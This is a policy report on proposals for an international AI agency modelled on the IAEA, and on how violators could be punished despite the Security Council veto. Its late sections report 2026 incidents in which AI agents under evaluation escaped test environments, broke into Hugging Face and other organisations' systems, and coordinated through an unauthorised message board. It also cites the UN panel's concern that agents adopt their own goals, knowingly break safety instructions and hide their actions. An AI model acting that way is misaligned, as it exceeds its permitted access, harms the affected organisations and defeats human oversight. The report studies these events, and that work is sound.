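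The argument follows the Acheson-Lilienthal report. If states keep large amounts of computing power under an agreed cap, inspectors must examine their training runs closely to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. If states cannot build such systems without the monopoly, inspectors mostly need to know where the chips are. The monopoly's lead, if large enough, might also discourage rivals from trying to catch up. That deterrent looks weak at present, because a monopoly that excluded China would have a determined competitor close behind it.

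Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the body might seize power for itself, that a few states might capture it and shut out the rest, or that great powers might refuse to join. They found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. They think the most feasible multilateral option is a non-proliferation regime, which would let the leading states keep the technology, but they also think it is too soon to say which approach is best. In *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei draws a similar lesson from 1946, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

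The handover would also be harder now than in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies do most of the work on AI. The US government could have offered its bomb plants to an international authority by treaty, but to hand over the country's AI industry it would have to take chips and models from some of the largest companies in the world.

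Emery-Xu and colleagues give the Security Council no role in their proposed monopoly and include no voting rule for punishing violators. Instead, they look for physical ways to stop a dangerous project. The monopoly could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons, or engineers could design the chips so that a large training run would not start until each major power had supplied a cryptographic key.

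The keys would give the United States and China a new veto. Either government could block a training run by withholding its key, whereas a permanent member's veto in the Security Council can protect a violator from punishment. Nobody would have to prove a violation or agree on a penalty before a run was stopped. The scheme depends on unproven technology and would cover only chips that require the keys. A state with enough other chips could train a model in secret, and the remaining members would again need some way to punish it.

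## The 2023 calls for an IAEA for AI and what they said about violators

Most of the best-known calls for an IAEA for AI date from a few months in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. In April the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel called in The Economist for an International Agency for AI. On 22 May Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever predicted in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. At the end of that month The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior UN officials, asked for a new agency, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, backed the idea on 12 June. In July *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), discussed it at greater length. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman had already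 proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in Chesterman (2021).

These writers copied the IAEA's inspections much more readily than its procedure for dealing with violators. OpenAI's founders, the Elders, and Ho and colleagues did not mention the Security Council.

### Powers to inspect and restrict

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever asked for the widest powers. Any project above a set level of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards", restrict how widely a developer deployed a system, and set the level of security around it. The authority would deal with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable.

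The power to restrict deployment goes beyond what the IAEA can do. The IAEA can report that a state is enriching uranium it should not have, but it cannot shut down the plant. An authority that can order developers to restrict deployment needs a way to deal with those that refuse, and OpenAI's founders did not propose one. They wrote about "efforts" rather than states. A government can usually force a company on its own territory to obey, but enforcement is hard when that government wants the company to continue.

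Ho and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, described four possible international bodies. Only the one they called an Advanced AI Governance Organization would monitor compliance, and they were not certain that it should. They set out a range of methods:

- States could report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement.
- The organisation could check whether each state had adopted good regulation and was enforcing it, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety.
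- Inspectors could find and visit large data centres, roughly as the IAEA visits nuclear sites.

They did not choose among these, and warned that agreement becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive.

Chesterman's main "red line" was the weaponisation of AI, which covered autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and any system that might be impossible to control or contain. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023), reports that his proposed agency would write safety standards, share information about dangerous systems and warn of emergencies. It would also develop forensic methods for tracing a "rogue" AI to whoever was responsible. Without such methods, a state accused by another over an escaped system could deny that the system was its own.

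The remaining calls were vaguer. The Elders wanted "robust safety protocols" on the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, but said nothing specific about inspection. Maas and Villalobos write that Marcus and Reuel's agency would convene experts and develop tools, but they mention no inspectors. Guterres told reporters he "would be favorable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA, according to VOA. He valued the IAEA as a source of expertise with limited regulatory functions, and pointed out that only member states could create an AI equivalent. His immediate plan, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023), was for a high-level advisory body.

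### Who would make the finding

At the IAEA, 35 governments vote on whether an inspector's report shows noncompliance. The 2023 calls for an AI equivalent offered little in place of that vote. In their post, OpenAI's founders proposed an authority that would test for compliance. Its staff would presumably judge the results, but the founders did not say who would govern the authority or whether member governments could overrule it. They wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

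Under Ho and colleagues' scheme, the organisation might certify states, and refusing a certificate would amount to a finding against the state. They did not specify a voting rule. They noted that a small club of like-minded states could decide quickly but might then struggle to bring in the others, and that the rules most need to cover the states whose companies lead in AI.

Chesterman came closest to saying who would decide whether a state is in violation. He would give continuous oversight to a Board of Governors, as the IAEA does, rather than to an annual conference of all members. If the board also used the IAEA's voting rules, a majority could find the United States or China in violation, and neither could veto the finding. The Elders, Guterres, and Marcus and Reuel (according to the review) named no body to make this decision.

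### What would happen to the violator

Only Ho and colleagues suggested specific pressures. States outside the system might lose access to AI technology or computing resources. Other states might also adopt "import restrictions on AI from countries that are not certified", much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification. Robert Trager, a co-author, soon helped develop this into a full certification scheme.

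Trade measures of this kind don't need a Security Council vote, so a permanent member cannot veto them. An import ban would hurt the states that sell AI abroad, chiefly the United States and China, so it could put pressure on the United States in a way that a cut in computing power could not. But many importing countries would be reluctant to give up some of the best models available. Ho and colleagues offered these measures mainly as reasons to join. They recognised that states might stay out of a stricter treaty for fear that others would cheat in secret, but they did not say what would happen to a member caught cheating.

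OpenAI's founders named no penalty for violators. They doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban on superintelligence, because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail. They gave this as a reason for building the technology themselves. The authority they proposed would face a smaller version of the same problem, since it would have to find any project above the threshold that didn't register.

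Chesterman proposed "a graduated approach to enforcement", a phrase that Maas and Villalobos quote without listing the steps. In Cosmos' *Redlining the robots*, he wrote that limits on dangerous AI would depend on "the choices of states as well as enforcement". The IAEA's procedure is also graduated, and its last step is the Security Council. If an AI agency copied the whole procedure, a veto could therefore block its last step too.

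The Elders urged a country or group of countries to ask, through the General Assembly, for the International Law Commission to draft the treaty. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto its work or the Assembly's request.

The Commission's 1994 draft statute for an international criminal court barred the court from prosecuting anyone over a situation that the Security Council was handling under Chapter VII unless the Council agreed. Any permanent member could therefore have vetoed such a prosecution. Governments reversed the rule when they negotiated the final text in Rome in 1998. The court may now proceed unless the Council votes to suspend the case for a year, so a veto lets the prosecution continue. An AI treaty could use the same device, which resembles the snapback in the Iran deal. The drawback was that China, Russia and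 the United States never joined the court.

Guterres returned to the subject in July, in the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, at the Council's first debate on AI. He welcomed the idea of a new UN entity and spoke of monitoring and shared expertise. Any referral from an agency like the IAEA would go to the Council, but he did not propose such referrals.

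### How the wider literature treated enforcement

Maas and Villalobos reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, handling emergencies, joint research and sharing benefits. They put OpenAI's authority, Chesterman's agency and the Elders' call under enforcement, Marcus and Reuel's agency under political consensus, and Ho and colleagues' organisation under both regulation and enforcement.

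The review defines enforcement as preventing the production, spread or irresponsible use of a dangerous technology. It lists bans, non-proliferation rules, export controls, monitoring, licensing and the tracking of key materials, all of which serve to prevent or detect violations. It does not list penalties, so a proposal could belong to the enforcement group without covering states that break the rules.

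A few earlier writers had gone further. In 2019, Nindler proposed an international enforcement agency for AI research whose rules the Security Council could back with force under Chapter VII in extreme cases. This is the clearest use of the Council in the review, though any permanent member could veto such action. Turchin and colleagues wanted a UN-backed agency "functionally equivalent to a world government", which avoids the veto by assuming that the great powers have already surrendered most of their independence. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy would give a global watchdog legal authority to halt unlawful projects, but the review does not report how it would do so against a nuclear-armed state.

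Gutierrez proposed a more detailed procedure. Member states would meet in a forum that decided by supermajority, and a permanent secretariat would issue alerts, modelled on Interpol's red notices, about dangerous systems. States and private developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board. No single government could block the process, but an alert would only be a warning, and other governments would still have to act on it.

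Maas and Villalobos conclude that most of the proposals "are vague" and do not develop the features an institution would need. They list as an open question whether the institution would decide by consensus or by simple majority. That choice determines whether a great power can block a finding against itself, so their criticism applies to how the proposals handle violators.

### Whether the omission was reasonable

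Leaving penalties out of a first statement made sense. OpenAI's founders titled their ideas "A starting point" and expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, followed by individual countries, before any agency existed. The Elders and Guterres wanted governments to begin talking. Baruch's experience in 1946 also suggests some caution, because his demand for penalties without a veto let the Soviet Union argue about the UN Charter instead of inspection.

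An agency's powers can also grow over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which renews the case for the model, points out that the IAEA's first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The safeguards are now extensive and intrusive, and the agency has 178 members.

But that growth took forty years. Maas and Villalobos cite two critics, Sepasspour and Law, who trace it from the agency's founding in 1957 through its first safeguards document in 1961 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 to stronger inspection powers in 1997. In 2023, Altman and his co-authors thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years. If they were even roughly right, an AI agency would have to acquire its powers much faster than the IAEA did.

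*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* lists the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement among the most common criticisms of the model, citing Chesterman himself among others. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued in June 2025 that events in Iran showed an IAEA for AI "would not be sufficient" to prevent international crises over AI (Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*). Israel had attacked the country the day after the IAEA's Board found it in noncompliance, without waiting for the Security Council.

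Leaving out penalties seems fair enough in a blog post or a press conference, but it is harder to defend once governments start to negotiate, because penalties affect whether they will join at all. A state that accepts limits on its own AI wants to know what will happen if its rival ignores them. If violations are referred to the Security Council and the rival can veto any action there, the state has less reason to sign, however good the inspectors are.

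### Objections to the nuclear model

Some critics rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons altogether. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a commentary for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the IAEA's methods would not work for AI, though they praised the agency's own record. They called its safeguards "extraordinarily successful", with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and credited it with helping to reverse violations everywhere but North Korea.

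Afina and Lewis gave two main reasons. First, states accepted nuclear controls because they feared nuclear war, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do. In June 2023, Afina and Lewis saw no "hard scientific evidence" that AI posed a comparable danger, and they worried that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms already happening to minorities and people in developing countries. Second, AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons because it is mostly software with many uses, and open-source release adds to the difficulty. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either.

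The objection that AI has no physical material to control is stronger for using AI than for training it. Afina and Lewis accepted that training can require supercomputers with tremendous processing power, and Ho and colleagues thought this dependence made large projects easier to track. Inspectors could therefore look for data centres in roughly the way they look for enrichment plants. Once someone has published a trained model, though, it cannot be locked up like uranium, and a later penalty would not undo the release.

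The argument about fear affects enforcement more directly. The Council has punished nuclear violators only when its permanent members agreed that the danger was serious enough. If governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, a permanent member can veto sanctions because it sincerely doubts the danger, even if it has no wish to protect an ally.

Afina and Lewis preferred other models. A regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration could require risk assessments and a staged release for AI products. An international agency could gather evidence, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, or set standards, as the International Telecommunication Union does. A scientific panel has no violators to deal with, so it avoids the problem of the veto, but it leaves nobody to act if a state builds something the panel has warned about.

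Ryan Nabil, a policy analyst, objected to a single UN agency for all of AI. In *Global AI Governance and the UN*, Nabil (2023) noted that political leaders were asking for quite different things under similar names. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wanted a research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, while Altman wanted an inspectorate. In a second article, *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argued that AI raises different problems in different fields and that a single agency was unlikely to handle them all well. It would also have to manage the competing priorities and values of UN members.

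This is a good argument against a general AI agency but a weaker one against the body OpenAI's founders described, which would have dealt only with existential risk from the largest projects. However, a narrow mandate would not remove the political divisions that produce vetoes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that the world would end up with several overlapping institutions instead of one. Some of these institutions could have their own penalties and others none.

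### The calls renewed, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 Chesterman had become pessimistic about the agency, writing in *Silicon Sovereigns* that there was "no appetite" politically for anything nearly as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. He noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an agency. Others kept calling for one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a 2025 proposal by Robinson for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the UN would convene by 2028 after immediate talks between the United States and China.

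The Elders also repeated their call after the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, when Mary Robinson, then their chair, complained that the commitments made there "remain voluntary" (Robinson, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*).

The idea came up again in the contest to succeed Guterres, whose term ends this December. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that the world should regulate AI as it does nuclear weapons. The interview appears in Lrytas' Lithuanian report *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She considered an agreement between the United States and China essential, and thought that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were becoming friends and that this could help.

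A-Baki also conceded that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem. She said its members should cooperate for everyone's benefit and that the Secretary-General could step in to help. A month earlier she had called for an overhaul of the Council, as Massoud (2026) reported in *UN secretary general candidate Ivonne Baki calls for Security Council overhaul*, but in the AFP interview she did not commit to seeking a change in the five states that hold the veto. She did not describe an inspecting agency or a penalty. Another candidate, Rafael Grossi, knows the referral procedure firsthand as head of the IAEA. Whoever wins may have limited influence, since member states will mostly shape the debates over AI rules and treaties, according to Envoy's *AI Will Test the Next UN Secretary-General*.

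Guterres made a more detailed appeal on 24 November 2026, again before the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked governments to agree on minimum standards for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks. He asked them to then work towards a multilateral framework with credible, independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted the framework within a year, with agreed safety measures and a testing regime as a possible start.

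Guterres was also firmer than in 2023 about the companies, which he said must be accountable in the same way as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. National regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug, but in the plan as reported, Guterres named no body with similar power over governments, and enforcement against states remains as undefined as it was in 2023.

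## The UN advisory body and the texts that followed it

Guterres backed the idea of an IAEA for AI in June 2023, but only governments could create one. He used his own authority to set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts serving in a personal capacity, which began work that October. Its tasks included considering what a new international AI agency might do, what form it might take and when. The experts decided against recommending one for the time being. Governments then adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024 and a General Assembly resolution in 2025, which led to a scientific panel and a yearly discussion. Neither text contains a penalty or gives the Security Council a role.

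### The interim report of December 2023

The advisory body's interim report did not choose an institution to copy. It listed seven functions that international governance of AI might need:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what its effects may be.
2. Make national and regional rules compatible and ground them in international norms.
3. Develop common standards for safety and risk management.
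4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Promote cooperation on talent, data and computing power.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Secure compliance and accountability, based on norms.

The body addressed compliance last. It said it could not rule out a need for binding norms and enforcement at the global level, though it thought non-binding norms could meet part of that need. It believed the UN had a special legitimacy to set norms where international security was at stake, but it did not want the UN to be the sole arbiter of AI governance.

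The advisory body suggested mild ways of holding states to account. States might report on their own conduct, as they do in the UN's periodic reviews of human rights, where other governments question a state and make recommendations that it is free to reject. Under the sixth function, the body also pointed to the IAEA's work on nuclear safety and security as a possible model for reporting AI incidents. In that work, states share information to reassure one another, and the IAEA makes no findings of noncompliance and no referrals to the Security Council.

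### Why the final report recommended no agency

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None included the power to inspect data centres or accuse governments of wrongdoing. The closest the report came to monitoring was to suggest that states use the dialogue to voluntarily share serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies.

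The body gave two reasons for not recommending an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. Its consultations had made clear that the case for one "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization". The report does not name these governments. The body also wanted to propose things the UN could realistically achieve within a year. One member, Viveros Álvarez, told Silicon Republic (*UN AI body*) that the group did not *yet* recommend an agency with enforcement functions.

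The experts also doubted the nuclear comparison. They described the IAEA as a bargain in which states shared the benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for guarantees against new weapons. They wrote that the bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected AI weapons to be neither. They also noted, as Zaidi and Dafoe had, that much of the most powerful AI is privately controlled.

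Even so, the report credits the IAEA with "perhaps the most visible censure" of states that fail to comply, and attributes this to inspections, monitoring and "the threat of Security Council action". The passage does not address how a permanent member's power to veto such action affects that threat. This is an odd omission, since Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on North Korea two years before the report was published.

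The UN advisory body gave more attention to two organisations that put pressure on states without the Security Council. One is the civil aviation body ICAO, whose market restrictions Ho and colleagues had already taken as a model. The other is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty, but its members review one another, and a bad review damages a country's reputation. The advisory body called both organisations useful templates for AI but did not work out how either model would apply to the United States or China.

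### When it would reconsider

If the risks of AI became "more serious, and more concentrated", the body thought that governments might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement. It suggested three possible thresholds:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
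- signs that AI systems are approaching superintelligence, which the body did not see in the systems of 2024

The agency the advisory body sketched could set safety standards, verify that states were keeping their obligations and investigate reports of misuse. It could also monitor systems with the potential to "threaten international peace and security" and report on serious breaches. The body did not say who would receive the agency's reports on breaches or whose vote would establish a breach. The UN Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, so the wording may mean that the agency would refer breaches to the Council, as the IAEA can, but that is an inference.

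The thresholds have a practical weakness because nobody is responsible for announcing that one has been crossed. The advisory body proposed that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left governments to decide whether to open negotiations. It acknowledged the danger in this, warning that waiting for the threat to emerge may leave it too late to respond.

### The Global Digital Compact

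World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out, as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Most of the Compact concerns digital matters other than AI, such as internet access and data. On AI, governments took up the advisory body's first two recommendations, committing to create a scientific panel and begin a global dialogue. They also asked the Secretary-General to look into voluntary funding to help poorer countries build AI capacity.

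The Compact is a political declaration, so it does not bind states as a treaty would. It applies only outside the military domain. It sets no limit on what a state may build, so there are no violations to detect.

In the Pact's chapter on reforming the UN, leaders promised to intensify efforts to agree on the veto's future, including possible limits on its scope and use, but they did not connect this to AI.

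### The resolution of August 2025

Governments then negotiated in New York for several months over how the two new bodies would work, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The Panel publishes one summary report a year and may also publish shorter briefs on particular themes. Its reports assess existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution gives the Panel no right to visit a laboratory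 or demand data from a company, so it could not carry out an inspection even if a government asked it to check on a rival.

Keeping scientists away from prescriptions helps balance two demands. Governments want assessments that take account of politics, while researchers need freedom from political influence to be credible. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that institutions decline when they lose this balance. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. A panel that had to declare governments in violation would probably find the balance much harder to keep.

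The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaign groups for up to two days a year. Under the resolution, it is a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing good practice, to help AI contribute to development and to narrow digital divides. Its topics include human oversight and the safety of AI systems. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary afterwards.

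The resolution provides less than the advisory body had asked for. The experts wanted two meetings a year, with time set aside for sharing serious incidents. The resolution provides one, with no item for incidents, although states could presumably raise them under the topic of safety. It also does not assign the Panel to watch for the thresholds at which an agency might become necessary.

Governments also tightened the exclusion of military AI over successive drafts. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from June, mentioned the non-military domain only to describe what the Compact covers. In the UN draft of 24 June, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. In the 17 July draft, the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue were "limited to" the non-military domain, and the final text kept that wording.

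The resolution does not mention the Security Council. The Panel presents its annual report to the Dialogue, and its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

### What the Panel has produced

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The Panel wrote that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's two co-chairs, said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (quoted in Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). At the launch, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026).

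The first thematic brief, in September, examined a summer incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it found no assurance that people can reliably keep AI agents under control today.

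That finding comes close to the first of the advisory body's thresholds. But the Panel may not prescribe policy, so it could not recommend the agency that the experts of 2024 had associated with that threshold. It suggested only that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Collective security is mainly the Council's responsibility within the UN, and Bengio attended a Council meeting on AI two days after the brief came out. The Panel's work can therefore reach the Council informally, but as expert advice rather than as an accusation against a state.

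Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the incident was a failure of corporate oversight, and that the Panel has turned it into a technical mystery while neglecting the ordinary law of corporate liability. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory body. The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests, since the Panel also blamed poor security practice. It still matters for enforcement, because national courts and regulators can deal with much of the problem if its main cause is companies' carelessness. An international agency becomes more important if similar training methods produce similar behaviour everywhere, because strict rules in one country would then not protect anyone from systems developed under lax rules in another.

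### What the Dialogue has produced

The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. On either count, participation was much broader than at earlier meetings on AI governance. The advisory body had found that 118 countries took part in none of the seven main initiatives outside the UN.

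The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. It identifies four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity.
- Deep divides remain in computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
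- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Verification and enforcement are not on the list. EJIL: Talk! found the same gap in the statements delegations submitted, which offered very little on where governments might meet to stop AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. It considered access to the technology the theme most likely to yield commitments. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* adds that AI in warfare was largely missing from the discussions and that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn them into action.

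Guterres had asked for something more demanding. In a United Nations transcript, Rebecca Finlay, who co-chaired one of the discussions, recalls him calling for common standards and verification methods. He urged the same on the Security Council again in November. The co-chairs' four points do not include verification of that kind, which would be the first half of an IAEA for AI.

The second Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution requires them to hold negotiations among governments on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first co-chairs as saying that governments still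 differ over the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The Assembly may use the 2027 review to decide whether and how the Panel and the Dialogue continue, so it is governments' next scheduled chance to give either of them stronger powers.

### Why enforcement is missing

The advisory body's stated reasons were that the case for an agency was unproven and that governments did not want to pay for one. The resolution bears out the second reason. It asks the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions, an arrangement that could not fund an inspectorate.

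The exclusion of military AI is also documented, and it helps to explain why the Security Council has no role, since a body confined to civilian matters has less reason to report to it. It does not explain why there is no enforcement at all, because a civilian mandate can be strict. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear material, and the aviation standards that the advisory body admired are for civil aircraft. Private companies train most frontier models, so a UN inspectorate could have examined a great deal without touching military AI.

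Consensus drafting is a plausible cause, though the evidence is indirect. Both texts passed without a vote, which gave negotiators a reason to leave out anything a government might oppose. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the same difficulty in the Dialogue, where including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes agreement harder. But consensus in the Assembly is only customary, and a determined majority can override objections. When Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future at the last moment, the Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment and then adopted the Pact. A majority that wanted enforcement could have insisted on it in the same way. The advisory body also decided against an agency, even though it needed only broad agreement among most of its experts.

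A more basic obstacle is that these texts do not bind states. The General Assembly can set up UN bodies, but it cannot oblige a state to limit its AI or admit inspectors. Until states accept such duties by treaty, as they did for the IAEA, an agency would have no rules to enforce and no violations to refer to the Security Council.

There is little direct evidence that the leading states resisted enforcement. No state forced a vote on the resolution in 2025. In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the Panel's members, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart since then. A government that objects to a panel of scientists would be unlikely to accept inspectors. It is reasonable to infer that negotiators knew this and limited their proposals, but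 none of these texts shows the United States or China removing an enforcement clause, and the drafts may never have contained one.

Doubts about the evidence were more justified in 2024 than they are now, because the Panel has since documented a case of the kind that the advisory body could only imagine. If unproven danger was the main obstacle, governments should be noticeably more willing to discuss verification when they review the Compact in September 2027. If they are not, cost and the attitude of the leading states will seem the more likely explanations.

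## What the permanent members have said about AI rules and the Council's role

The General Assembly's texts on AI give the Security Council no role, but the Council has held its own meetings on AI since July 2023. No AI agreement exists for a state to break, so the Council has not yet considered an alleged violation, and its meetings don't show how a permanent member would vote on a referral. But they do show which members want international rules at all, which matters because an agency would have no violations to refer without rules.

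### The early meetings

Britain convened the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. At the meeting, China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all. He thought experts should first study AI in more specialised forums, and that this might take several years.

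The United States called a Council meeting on 19 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The discussion ranged from peacekeeping to autonomous weapons and AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024).

By the next debate, in September 2025, Donald Trump was president and American policy had changed. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) contrasts this with the many speakers, including the British deputy prime minister, who wanted formal measures to control military AI.

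That December, four of the Council's fifteen members issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* recounts that Slovenia drafted it and Denmark, France and Greece supported it. France was the only permanent member to sign. The statement contained no commitments, so the other four permanent members would have given up little by joining.

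### The incidents of 2026

Before 2026 the Council had mostly discussed how people might use AI, but that year it had to consider actions that AI systems had taken against their developers' instructions.

The most serious known case was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which the UN's scientific panel examined. OpenAI's agents had escaped the company's closed test environments. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

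OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

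In each of these cases the developer was an American company, and no government appears to have ordered the intrusion. Nuclear inspectors usually investigate a programme that a state runs and may be hiding, but in these cases the company often knew more than its government did, and the victims were sometimes other American organisations.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its Council presidency in September to call a ministerial meeting on the risks of frontier AI. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting, which was the Council's first devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

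Four people briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the scientific panel; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face. Zhang (2026) reported in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* that the two Chinese developers were also expected, but neither is among the speakers in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Most of the following table comes from the Xinhua article, and Bengio's call for licences comes from Stanciuc's report.

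| Speaker | Limits on developers | Incident reporting | Standards and verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Licences for frontier AI | A common definition of an incident and a shared way to report one | International agreements that promote AI which is safe by design |
| Altman | No building of systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe | Fast, accurate reports, and secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks |
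| Amodei | Narrow bans that every state could accept, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons | Notice of incidents that matter for global security | Common tests, and systems that let states assess frontier AI and verify commitments |
| Delangue | Less development behind closed doors | Compulsory sharing of the full record of what an agent did | Stronger global standards for monitoring incidents |

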